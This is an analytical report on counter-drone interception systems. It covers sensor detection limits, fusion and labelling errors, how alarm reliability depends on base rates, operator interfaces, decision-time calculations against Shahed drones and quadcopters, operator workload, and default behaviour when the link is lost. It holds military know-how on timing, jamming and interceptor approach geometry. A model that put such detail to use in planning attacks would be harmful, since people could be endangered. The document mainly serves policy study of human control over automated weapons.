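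Thermal cameras work in complete darkness, but they can miss drones. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center trained detectors on public thermal datasets. Even the best one missed more than 40 percent of drones in single frames. It did worst with very small targets, cluttered city backgrounds and thermal crossover, when a drone is about as warm as whatever is behind it. Filming for several seconds gives the detector many chances to find a drone, although one that blends into a warm roof will stay hidden until it moves on. The choice of training data mattered more than the size or generation of the model, so buying a newer model may not help much.

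Microphones need no line of sight, but they usually reach only a few hundred metres, and wind or traffic can drown out a drone. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) tested their software on recordings from Ukrainian combat zones. They raised its F1 score, which combines the share of drones found with the share of alarms that are correct, from 55.4 to 78.6 percent. If those two shares were equal, the improved detector would miss about one drone in five, and about one in five of its alarms would be false. They put all small drones in one class because people often can't tell the types apart by ear, so an operator with headphones would be unable to check the type of drone reliably.

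### From detections to a labelled track

Fusion software first matches new sensor detections to existing tracks. For each track, it predicts where the object should be by now and looks for a detection close to that point. A detection that fits no track starts a new one.

Next, it updates the estimate. A standard method, the Kalman filter, takes a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement:

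new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance)

The variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the software predicts that an object is 5,000 m away, with a typical error of 100 m, and the radar measures 5,060 m, with a typical error of 50 m. K is then 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 2,500), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 5,048 m, with a calculated typical error of about 45 m. In this basic version of the filter, the calculated error shrinks by the same amount whatever distance the radar measures. It therefore shrinks even if the software has matched the track with a detection of another aircraft and made the estimate wrong.

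Combining several sensors can compensate for the weaknesses of each. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) describes a test flight in which a Kalman filter combined data from a radar and from radio sensors placed around a field. The radar became unreliable beyond about 800 m, where the radio sensors worked well. However, the radio sensors delivered a position only every 3.88 seconds, and a Shahed at cruising speed covers about 200 m in that time.

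The software then classifies the object by combining clues such as speed, reflections and the camera's result into a score. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) reports that most recent systems use learned weights or simple averaging and do not explicitly model each sensor's reliability. Simple averaging gives a camera in fog as much weight as one in clear air. More elaborate methods can lower the weight of sensors that disagree. In one trial the paper cites, this made no difference because the sensors hardly ever disagreed, so the trial hardly tested the cases where an operator would most want help.

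Finally, a threshold turns the score into a label. A low threshold catches more drones but also raises more false alarms, and this trade-off can be steep. The radio researchers retrained their detector to recognise lone controllers and capped its false confirmations. Across all three drone models, the false-confirmation rate fell from 35 to 5 percent, but the share of connected drones that the detector confirmed also fell, from 90 to 40 percent, and it left 42 percent of scans undecided. An undecided result is still useful if somebody has time to look into it.

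A detection threshold that suits one site may not suit another. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) therefore sets the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1 or 5 percent on familiar background noise, then measures the rate again on traffic and other unfamiliar sounds. An operator who has moved to a new site would want to know the second rate.

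### How a label ends up on the wrong object

Some errors occur because objects such as birds and balloons resemble drones. Others occur when the software matches detections to tracks. If two aircraft fly close together, the software may merge them into a single track, so the operator sees one dot labelled "Shahed" where there is a Shahed and a helicopter. The software may also swap the labels of two tracks if they cross and the sensor briefly loses both. This is a particular risk for interceptor drones because they have to fly right up to their targets. If the labels swap during a missed attack, the next interceptor may chase the first one instead of the target.

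Swarms make matching harder because the drones look alike and move together. *EECTracker* (2026), a paper on tracking swarms from an airborne camera, reports that brief gaps in observation can still interrupt tracks and mix up the drones' identities.

Software can also identify a drone correctly without revealing whose it is. None of the sensors described above measures ownership, so that information has to come from a flight plan, an identification signal or a phone call. In Texas on 25 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down what the government called a "seemingly threatening" drone. *'Our heads are exploding'* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reported that the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. The government's statement placed it in military airspace but did not explain what else had made it seem threatening. Members of Congress blamed poor coordination between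 the agencies.

Two weeks earlier, border officers near El Paso had fired a laser of the same type at a supposed cartel drone. Several media reports identified the object as a Mylar balloon (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*), but Funk and Toropin wrote that the laser hit nothing. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate both incidents (Reuters report on the website of the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026). Similar misidentifications have killed people aboard crewed aircraft, as a later section describes.

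### What accuracy figures leave out

Many of the highest published accuracy figures come from easy tests. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey, includes a radio classifier that was right 99.7 percent of the time with two classes but only 46.8 percent with ten, though another method in the survey reached 99.5 percent with ten. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) reports a radio detector that missed only 13 of 1,776 samples containing a drone, but identified the correct type out of four just 65 percent of the time. An operator who wants to tell a hobby drone from a dangerous one needs to know the type, so the 65 percent figure is more relevant.

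In the same work, the acoustic model scored 98.1 percent, but a crude statistical method using four features scored 93.3 percent on the same recordings. The drone-free audio came from unrelated collections, so the recordings with and without drones also differed in other ways. The developers built and tested the fusion software too, but could not report its accuracy because their radio, sound and image data came from separate collections and had not been recorded together.

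Software can recognise objects well at a fixed site. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes cameras that protect birds of prey at wind turbines. After training on 680,000 labelled images, the software was 98.2 percent accurate on independent test data. But there was an airfield nearby, and including pictures of paragliders significantly increased the number of objects misclassified as birds.

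There is little public evidence about complete commercial systems. Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues wrote in *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (2024) that evidence did not support the performance claims for these systems and that no standard test existed. COURAGEOUS has run trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain, using drones with GPS loggers to record their true positions. The project is withholding the performance data because the systems protect critical infrastructure. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the manufacturers' figures.

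The COURAGEOUS method scores a system by how long its output is right or wrong. If a drone flies for ten minutes and the system identifies and tracks it for seven, the method records seven minutes of true positives and three of false negatives. This is a fair measure of surveillance but a poor guide to the risk of a wrong attack, because a false label that lasts 20 seconds barely affects the total yet may last long enough for an interceptor to be launched.

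### Why the same alarm means different things in different places

Even a known error rate doesn't tell the operator how likely an alarm is to be right. That also depends on how many of the objects in the sky are hostile. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(hostile, given a flag) = P(flag, given hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ P(flag)

Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 99 percent of hostile tracks and 2 percent of harmless ones. The radio detector in *DroneShield-AI* had a higher false alarm rate, flagging 14 of 384 harmless samples, or 3.6 percent. The hypothetical classifier processes 1,000 tracks over a stadium, of which five are hostile, and 1,000 in a mass raid, of which 900 are hostile.

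| | Stadium | Mass raid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 5 | 900 |
| Hostile tracks flagged | 4.95 | 891 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 19.9 | 2 |
| Share of flagged tracks that are hostile | 20% | 99.8% |
| Share if a second, independent sensor also flags them | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Hostile tracks missed by one sensor | 0.05 | 9 |
| Hostile tracks missed if both sensors must agree | 0.1 | 18 |

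Over the stadium, an operator who approves every flag sends interceptors at four harmless objects for each hostile one. Checking about 25 flagged tracks by other means is manageable and would prevent most of these mistakes. In the mass raid, the operator would have to check 893 flagged tracks to find the two harmless ones while more Shaheds arrived.

However, a harmless aircraft is no safer in the raid. A helicopter has the same 2 percent chance of being wrongly flagged in both places, and an operator is much less likely to question the flag in the raid. Keeping friendly aircraft out of the area, or feeding their positions into the system, would protect their crews better than asking the operator to approve each of the 893 attacks.

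The second sensor raises the stadium figure from 20 to 92 percent only because its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If it made all the same errors, the figure would stay at 20 percent even when both sensors agreed. Most real pairs of sensors fall somewhere between these two cases. A radar and a camera, for example, might both misidentify a large bird as a drone. A radio detector is less likely to do so because birds don't transmit radio signals. But a rule that required a radio signal before every attack would let through any drone that flies without transmitting.

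In the raid, requiring both sensors to agree would prevent about two wrong attacks but let nine more hostile drones through. A commander might accept that near a busy airport but not beside a power station.

Even with perfect drone detection, police would still have to judge whether the person flying a drone had hostile intent. In the COURAGEOUS review of more than 200 European drone incidents, the largest group of operators, 55 percent, often broke the rules but did not necessarily mean any harm. The review classed 10 percent as terrorist.

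### What the screen should show

An operator who sees only the fused label has no independent evidence to check it against. Live video lets the operator make a second identification, though it isn't fully independent if the software used the same camera. A list of approved flights is better for recognizing a friendly aircraft, provided the software hasn't already used it. The operator also needs a reason to check, because people tend to accept labels, as a later section explains.

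Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examined what operators need from a screen. She wrote the study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, from interviews with specialists and existing research, much of it on automated cars. It contains no new experiment with weapon operators, but its three main requirements apply well to interceptors:

- Observability: the operator can monitor the system's status. For a fused track, this should include which sensors support the label, how old the last detection is and whether the software recently lost the object.
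- Predictability: the operator understands how the system will behave, including what the drone will do if it doesn't recognise the target.
- Directability: the operator can influence the system, for instance by pointing a camera at the object or cancelling the attack.

Puscas also uses a standard model of situation awareness, in which a person perceives objects, understands what they mean and predicts what will happen next. A map with a moving dot lets the operator perceive an object. To understand that the dot is probably an air ambulance, the operator has to know there is a hospital under its path. The operator can then expect it to slow down and land.

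One common proposal is to display a probability, such as an 87 percent chance that the object is a legitimate target. Puscas doubts that this helps, because the operator still has to decide whether 87 percent is enough and what the other 13 percent means. Base rates are another reason for doubt. Suppose the developers calibrated the score on equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects. Evidence that produces a score of 87 percent is then about 6.7 times (87 ÷ 13) as likely to come from a hostile object as from a harmless one. The true probability that the object is hostile would be about 3 percent over the illustrative stadium and about 98 percent in the mass raid. Unless the software adjusts for the setting, the operator would see 87 percent in both cases, although the score could justify an attack only in the raid.

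Uncertainty is still worth showing in some form. Puscas cites studies in which people performed better, and took over from an automated system more successfully, when they knew how uncertain it was. One specialist she interviewed wanted systems that can tell the operator "I do not know". For an interceptor, a message such as "camera and radar disagree" would be more useful than a percentage because it gives the operator something to investigate.

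More information can also hinder the operator, because detailed explanations take time to read during an attack and a persuasive one may lead the operator to trust a wrong label. Some of the engineers Puscas cites also object to simple screens, because a tidy display can hide complexity without reducing it. Training therefore matters as much as layout. Puscas quotes a US Army psychologist who concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

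### When the drone makes the final identification

All this assumes that the evidence reaches the operator. But the onboard sensors of an interceptor like MaXon's get the closest view of the target only after the operator has approved the attack. If the ground software has merged two aircraft into one track, or the target has turned since the last radar update, the drone may find the wrong object first and treat it as the approved target.

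On-board identification can still prevent mistakes. A camera at close range makes different errors from a radar several kilometres away, so it could serve as the second sensor in the stadium example and raise the share of correct attacks from 20 to 92 percent without a human watching. This works only if the software can reject the target. Software that locks onto whatever is flying near the predicted point does not check the radar's identification. Before buying such a system, a police force or army should ask how often the drone turned away from birds, helicopters and friendly drones in tests.

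The operator can check the best evidence, the drone's own images, only if the drone sends back video or at least one clear still before the strike, the link works, and there is time to look. Sending the picture would be worthwhile even when nobody can act on it, because most interceptors destroy themselves and any recording kept only on board is likely to be lost. Investigators would then have the ground track and its label, but not the image on which the drone based its attack.

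### Should the fusion software count as the weapon?

When ground software picks the targets and the drone only flies to them, a safety review of the drone alone would miss the most important decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and directs the attack should count as an autonomous weapon system. The US definition covers systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and CSIS observes that it doesn't require the system to fly. CSIS writes that, in practice, people still apply the category to the drone or missile. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive that contains the definition, and CSIS wants the new version to cover the software explicitly.

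CSIS calls this software the orchestration layer. The main example it gives is Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield system that combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports sent through chatbots. CSIS expects such software to soon choose and attack targets without an operator. It wants the United States to build and test more of this software, and doesn't call for a ban.

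The argument is convincing for a battery whose ground software chooses a track and launches an interceptor by itself, because a review that counted only the drone as a weapon would not cover the fusion errors described above. But CSIS also proposes a much wider scope, covering any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. That could include an intelligence program that suggests where to point a camera, and a rule that broad would be difficult to apply.

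The narrower definition covers software that attacks without further human intervention, so it excludes any system whose operator must press a button for each target. But if the operator's screen shows only the fused label, the software has still in effect chosen the target. A review would have to examine what information the operator receives as well as whether the operator must approve each target.

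## How much time there is to approve or stop an interception

An operator with a live camera picture and a list of approved flights still needs time to look at them. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere write in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (2026) that operators in many high-risk situations may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect a drone, classify it, alert the right people and respond. The time available can be several minutes, or there may be none at all, depending mainly on how far away the sensors pick up the target, how fast it flies and how far out the interceptor has to stop it.

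### Calculating the decision window

In the simplest case, the target flies straight towards the place where the interceptor is parked. The defenders want to stop it before it crosses a keep-out line some distance away. The time left for a human decision is:

decision window = (detection range − keep-out distance) ÷ target speed − keep-out distance ÷ interceptor speed − time to classify and launch

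The time available for an interception runs from when the sensors detect the target to when the target reaches the keep-out line. The software and crew need some of that time to classify the object and launch the interceptor, and the interceptor needs some to fly to the line. The operator has the remaining time to decide.

Suppose that classifying an object and launching an interceptor take 15 seconds in total. A radar detects a Shahed 15 km away, flying towards it at 185 km/h, and a 300 km/h interceptor has to stop it 5 km away. The Shahed needs 195 seconds to reach that point and the interceptor needs 60, which leaves the operator 120 seconds, enough to point a camera at the object and phone the nearest airfield. Now suppose that the sensors detect a quadcopter 1 km away, flying at 20 m/s, and a 30 m/s interceptor has to stop it 300 m away. The quadcopter needs 35 seconds and the interceptor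 10, so the operator has 10 seconds, enough to glance at a picture that is already on the screen.

The time to approve or stop an interception of a Shahed shrinks quickly as the drone's speed rises. Even the propeller-driven versions may cruise at 200 to 250 km/h, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones*.

| Target | Time to reach the line | Interceptor's flight | Classify and launch | Decision window |
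|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed at 185 km/h | 195 s | 60 s | 15 s | 120 s |
| Shahed at 250 km/h | 144 s | 60 s | 15 s | 69 s |
| Jet Shahed at 400 km/h | 90 s | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Jet Shahed at 500 km/h | 72 s | 60 s | 15 s | −3 s |
| Quadcopter at 20 m/s | 35 s | 10 s | 15 s | 10 s |

A negative window means even an instant decision would come too late. The radar would have to detect the 500 km/h jet 32 km away to give the operator two minutes. Jets are no longer rare. They made up 64 of the 433 drones in a Russian attack that ended on 1 November, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026), and 66 of 112 on 25 November, according to h.ua's *Росія атакувала Україну 112 безпілотниками* (2026).

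Moving the keep-out line outwards gives the operator less time because the target reaches the line sooner and the interceptor has further to fly. In the first example, each extra kilometre reduces the operator's time by about 31 seconds, so a line just under 9 km out would leave no time at all.

The formula also counts time from detection, when the operator may see only a dot. If a camera can't recognise the Shahed until it is 8 km away, the Shahed is then 58 seconds from the line, and the interceptor needs 60 seconds to get there. An operator who waits for the camera before launching will therefore be at least two seconds too late.

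Small drones leave even less time to decide. At the speeds above, a quadcopter detected less than 800 m away leaves none. A Ukrainian air-defence officer, Senior Lieutenant Vorobiov, said in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* that basketball-sized drones are his hardest targets because "we have no detection there" and soldiers have to spot them by eye. The assumed 15 seconds may also be optimistic, since a table of interceptors by Butterworth-Hayes lists the Ukrainian Zerov-8 as needing 30 seconds just to take off. With that delay, the quadcopter would cross the line first.

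#### When the interceptor has to chase

A head-on approach is easier for the defenders, since even a slow interceptor can meet a fast target once. Each second of hesitation matters much more in a chase. Defence Blog quotes a Ukrainian called Ramzes, who describes an interceptor flying at 310 km/h behind a Shahed flying at 300 km/h. He says the interceptor would have to chase the Shahed from Kharkiv region to somewhere over Cherkasy region to catch it, and its battery would run out first.

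A Shahed flying at 300 km/h covers 83 m in one second, and an interceptor only 10 km/h faster needs 30 seconds to recover that distance. If the operator hesitated for half a minute, the interceptor would need 15 minutes to catch up. The trade site Unmanned Airspace gives the total endurance of one Ukrainian interceptor, the JEDI, as 12 to 15 minutes. Against a Shahed at 185 km/h, a 300 km/h interceptor needs only 1.6 seconds to make up for each second of delay.

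Good positioning gives a crew time to look at the target. In ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026), a Ukrainian pilot called Oleh describes studying the Shaheds' routes, picking a spot and waiting there, often for hours. After take-off, he has about ten minutes for the whole interception, including steering by hand.

#### Launching before deciding

The crew can also launch the interceptor first and decide while it is in the air. If the interceptor takes off as soon as the software has labelled the target and then waits at the keep-out line, its flight there no longer cuts into the operator's time to decide. The window grows from 120 to 180 seconds for the Shahed and from 10 to 20 seconds for the quadcopter, minus the few seconds that the final order and attack take. LITAVR uses the same approach in a chase, with the operator confirming the strike after the drone has caught up with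 the target.

This uses up flights, and some interceptors, on targets that the operator then rejects. The operator's decision also depends on a working link at the end of the interception, when the drone is furthest from the control station and possibly closest to a jammer.

### When many targets arrive together

So far the operator has had only one target. Suppose instead that ten arrive every minute and each takes 15 seconds to review. That is 150 seconds of work every minute, enough to keep two and a half operators fully occupied.

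Three operators would struggle to keep up, because drones don't arrive at even intervals. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and review times that vary widely around the average), they would be busy 83 percent of the time, and a target would wait about 21 seconds on average before anyone looked at it. With four operators, the average wait falls to about 3 seconds. A 21-second wait still leaves time for review within a Shahed's two-minute window, but a quadcopter's ten-second window is too short for a 15-second review even without a queue.

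Experiments also suggest leaving operators some spare time. In one simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight, and their performance and awareness of the situation fell markedly when they managed 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12. The researchers proposed that performance starts to suffer when operators are busy 70 percent of the time. At that limit, ten targets a minute would require 3.6 people, which again rounds up to four.

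A single operator can review four of the ten targets. If the interceptors need confirmation before attacking, they leave the other six alone, whereas under a veto system they attack all six without human review.

#### How large the raids are

Ten a minute is a high but not absurd rate. On 24 March 2026, Russia launched 556 drones at Ukraine between 09:00 and 18:00, or about one a minute across the whole country, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026). A larger attack in May, described in Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push*, lasted more than 30 hours, so its average rate was slightly lower.

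Attacks on one city can be denser. Moscow's mayor said that about 600 drones headed for the capital during one night in August, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine launches one of its largest aerial attacks of the war* (2026). Spread over eight hours, that is a little more than one drone a minute. If most came within an hour, the rate would approach ten a minute. Russia has since reported larger totals, including 1,336 drones in one night, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026), but we can infer little from a national total about how many drones appeared on any one operator's screen at once.

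The crews' results suggest that the average pace of interceptions is manageable. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026) reports a claim by Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, that one crew brought down 120 targets in 36 hours in May, or one every 18 minutes. The difficulty comes when a dozen targets appear within a few minutes.

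Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) reports that crews can launch several dozen multicopter interceptors within a short time, so launching is unlikely to be what slows the defenders. If each approval took 15 seconds, one person would need nine minutes to approve three dozen launches.

#### How many drones one person can supervise

Estimates of how many drones one person can handle range from about three to a hundred, mostly because the researchers gave people different work. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes field exercises in which one commander ran a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones. The commander issued tactics, such as watching the outside of a building, and the software picked drones with suitable cameras. They completed the missions, although their estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold.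 According to ZME Science, the overload often came from devising a new tactic or reassigning tasks, more than from the number of robots.

Aerospace America reports that researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center asked operators about supervising several aircraft. The operators said they could deal with only one problem at a time, and the researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task". One of the researchers, Michael Politowicz, cautioned that the number of vehicles an operator can supervise depends on what they have to do.

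Approving interceptions is closer to the NASA task. A commander can send fifty drones to watch a building with one order, but fifty radar tracks may be fifty different objects, which the operator would have to judge separately. The operator could approve intercepting a whole formation at once, which is reasonable if everything in it came from the same direction at the same speed. But if the software had grouped a helicopter with the formation, the operator would approve intercepting it without checking it separately.

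Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that estimates of how many drones a person can control must include the time drones spend waiting for that person, because long waits can make the whole system fail. In simulations with remote pilots, when a single drone's collision alert sounded, pilots took about 15 seconds to start an evasive manoeuvre, even if they had been looking at another drone. When two alerts sounded together, pilots dealt first with the drone on their main display, and the other drone waited 30 seconds.

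### Stopping an interceptor in flight

Once the interceptor is flying, the operator can still prevent a wrong attack if the order to break off arrives early enough. The latest useful moment to notice a mistake is:

time of impact − (operator's reaction + link delay + time the drone needs to turn away)

Suppose the operator reacts in 2.7 seconds, the average in driving experiments. Sending video to the operator and the order back to the drone takes another half second over a ground radio link, or about 1.5 seconds through a high-orbit satellite. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 1 g needs 3.2 seconds to move 50 m off its path, a modest clearance for a helicopter. Over the radio link, these three times add up to 6.4 seconds.

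Whether the operator has 6.4 seconds depends on the direction of approach. In 2025 the British firm TechEx showed two interceptors that detect targets about 500 m and 300 m away, according to Unmanned Airspace. With the 500 m range, an interceptor flying at 300 km/h towards an object approaching at 185 km/h hits it 3.7 seconds after detecting it, so an operator who sees a helicopter on the screen is too late to cancel. If the same interceptor comes from behind, it closes at only 115 km/h and the operator has almost 16 seconds, including about nine to look at the picture. MaXon's operator may choose how the interceptor approaches, and a rule to attack from behind whenever speed allows would make the power to cancel much more useful.

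Some drones may not accept commands in the last phase of an interception. In sUAS News' *Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor* (2026), the Ukrainian company Yartura says that software takes total control of its Dancer 4.5.0 for that phase, which makes the drone immune to jamming. The company says that if the first pass misses, the software plans another and keeps attacking until it hits. The text mentions no way to call the drone off. If the drone accepts no signals in that phase, an operator can cancel the attack only before the phase begins, and a single approval covers as many attacks as the battery allows.

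A designer can make a drone that steers itself through jamming and still obeys any cancel order that gets through. But jamming can block the order, so buyers should assume that cancelling may fail in a serious attack, even if it works on quiet nights.

#### Where everything comes down

The Dancer interceptor weighs 6.8 kg and carries 1 kg of explosive. If an operator cancels an interception, the drone could wait for another target, land, or fly to an empty area that the crew has chosen beforehand. Near the end of a 15-minute flight, it may not have enough battery left to do any of these. Operators who know this will be reluctant to cancel, because over a city the drone could come down on a street with a live warhead.

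A successful interception poses a similar problem because debris falls to the ground. On the night of 28 November 2026, Ukrainian forces shot down or jammed 141 of 162 drones, and debris fell at seven places, according to h.ua's *Росія атакувала Україну 162 безпілотниками* (2026). Three nights earlier, they downed or jammed 88 drones, and debris fell at 13 places.

The operator has some influence over where the wreckage lands. A Shahed at 185 km/h covers about 50 m every second, so waiting half a minute moves the crash roughly 1.5 km along its path. Wreckage also keeps moving forward as it falls. From a height of 1,000 m it could travel up to 700 m further, though air resistance would reduce this. An operator who wants to keep wreckage off a hospital therefore has to decide well before the Shahed reaches it, or let the Shahed pass and attack it on the far side.

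### People who only watch

An operator with a veto has to monitor a process that usually runs by itself and step in quickly on the rare occasion when it goes wrong. People are bad at this, and not only because they get bored. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and varied how much of the task it took over. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought this was most likely because automation had turned them from active participants into passive observers.

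How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they kept. This supports giving the interceptor operator real work before the critical moment, such as choosing the target or pointing the camera. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compares several divisions of labour between person and computer, and presents intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. This involvement adds to their workload, so an operator who actively handles every target stays alert but handles fewer of them.

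#### How long people take to step in

The best measurements come from cars that hand control back to the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came after a warning that counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no need to hurry.

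People took over faster in urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds in the most urgent and 3.95 in the least. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.3 seconds, while having practised a takeover once saved a second. People responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a warning they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, though few studies compared the two. For an interceptor crew, a drill before each shift and an audible alert would be easy ways to gain a couple of seconds.

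A faster response isn't necessarily a better one. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with more time responded later but better, and that a fully distracted driver needed at least 7 seconds. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a talk about the same results, lists further weaknesses. The participants knew they were in an experiment, the averages hide slow individuals who might have crashed, and the analysis measured how fast people took over but not how well.

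A remote pilot who gets a collision warning has to work out a safe manoeuvre and may have to talk to air traffic control. In simulations, pilots took about 10 seconds to respond to an urgent warning and about 18 seconds to respond to a less urgent one. Controlling three or five drones instead of one didn't significantly slow their response to a single alert.

These figures only partly apply to interceptors. Pressing a cancel button is easier than making an evasive manoeuvre, so the physical response should take about as long as a driver's. The judgment is harder than a driver's because the operator has to recognise a distant object on a screen instead of seeing it directly, and may also have to find out whose it is. Ten seconds or more seems a better guess than three for an operator who starts with only an alert.

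Both sets of figures are also too optimistic, because in most of these experiments something prompted the person to act. Software that has labelled a helicopter as a Shahed with high confidence will raise no alarm, so the operator has to notice the mistake unprompted. Neither the driving nor the piloting averages measure how long that takes.

### What happens when nobody answers

Because of workload, a lost link or a slow reaction, an interceptor can reach the point of attack before the operator has answered. It then attacks if the operator only has a veto, but breaks off if it needs the operator's confirmation. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, favours confirmation because it keeps the operator actively engaged, but makes an exception when almost no time remains.

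The better default depends on how likely the target is to be hostile and how bad each mistake would be. Attacking without an answer does less expected harm if:

P(hostile) × harm of missing a hostile drone > P(harmless) × harm of attacking a harmless object

In the previous section's examples, 99.8 percent of the tracks that the software flagged in a mass raid were hostile. Breaking off would be the better default there only if hitting a harmless object were about 500 times as bad as letting a hostile drone through. Over the stadium, 20 percent of flagged tracks were hostile, so breaking off is better if hitting a harmless object does more than a quarter as much harm as letting a hostile drone through. It could easily do that much harm above a crowd, because the interceptor and the object it hits both fall on people.

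But the 500 to 1 ratio is less decisive than it looks, because many attackers are decoys that do little harm if they get through, and a gun or a second interceptor would shoot down some attackers. Losing a helicopter with a crew of four is much worse than missing a decoy. The more defences there are behind the interceptor, the less risky it is for a commander to break off.

If interceptors break off when they lose their link to the operator, an enemy can stop them by jamming it. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian manufacturers have begun fitting attack drones with jammers to defeat Ukraine's cheaper interceptors, so a Shahed could carry its own protection. If interceptors instead attack when the link is lost, jamming does not protect the Shahed, but the operator cannot stop any interceptor within the jammer's range.

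A system can distinguish a lost link from an operator who hasn't answered by exchanging a short signal with the control station every second. If the signal is still arriving, the operator is probably busy or unsure, and the drone can wait or another operator can take over. If the signal stops, the drone has to follow its preset rule. A good system would also record whether the operator opened the track, because under a veto, a log that records only cancellations doesn't show whether the operator looked and agreed or nobody looked.

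The rule for a lost link could change during the flight. An interceptor that loses its link soon after launch, with only a radar track to go on, could break off with little downside. The case for continuing is much stronger if the link fails after the operator has seen the target on camera and confirmed it. A commander could also allow the attack only if the drone's own camera recognises a Shahed and the target is still within the approved area. This relies on the recognition software, but it requires one more piece of evidence than a plain veto.

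### Are people too slow?

Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said in 2021 that a swarm might one day demand faster decisions than one person could make, according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*. DroneXL reports that Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, expects walls of pilotless interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects a target. A later section covers the exemption in US policy for defence against time-critical attacks.

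The system tested near Kharkiv in June automated the flying but left the choice of target to an operator. Euromaidan Press wrote of the test that autonomous interception removes the human reaction time that holds up air defence. The test can only support that claim for piloting, and doesn't show that the operator's judgment is a bottleneck.

The claim is wrong for single propeller-driven Shaheds at any of the speeds above, provided the radar sees them at 15 km. It is right for a quadcopter that appears less than 800 m away or a 500 km/h jet that appears at 15 km, because a person can't usefully approve the launch in either case, though they may still be able to cancel the attack. Between those cases, the answer depends on how many targets arrive together and how many people are available to review them.

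Defenders can gain time in several ways. Each kilometre of extra warning from a radar post further out gives the operator 19 more seconds against a 185 km/h Shahed, but only 7 against a 500 km/h jet. More operators shorten the queue, but they can't lengthen the window for any one target. An interceptor already in the air saves the launch time and part of the flight time. The Ukrainian company Besomar claims its drone can wait up to two hours for a target, according to DW. Keeping such drones up all night takes several of them in rotation, and a drone built for endurance may be too slow to catch the jets.

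The software could also send only doubtful tracks to the operator. If one in five needed human review, ten arrivals a minute would leave two to check, which would take half of one person's time. The system would attack the other eight on preset limits alone. This is a sensible use of the operator's limited attention if the software reliably identifies doubtful tracks, but the operator would not be sent a helicopter that the software had mislabelled with high confidence.

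Some of the time pressure comes from the organisation rather than the enemy. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) separates time that is inherently scarce, as when a missile is on its way, from scarcity that commanders create by expecting people to keep up with a machine. Its example of the second is an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call into Israel's use of AI to list bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, though no incoming attack forced that pace, and another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Interceptor crews are inherently short of time, but a unit that ranked its operators by interceptions per hour would leave them even less, including when radar gave them two minutes' warning.

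Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that fast software gives people more time to think. Writing about nuclear early warning, they point out that someone has to check the software's answer, which can take as long as the software saved. In the Shahed example, cutting classification and launch from 15 seconds to 5 gives the operator ten more seconds. If the new software's explanations are less clear, the operator may need all ten to work out the reason for the label.

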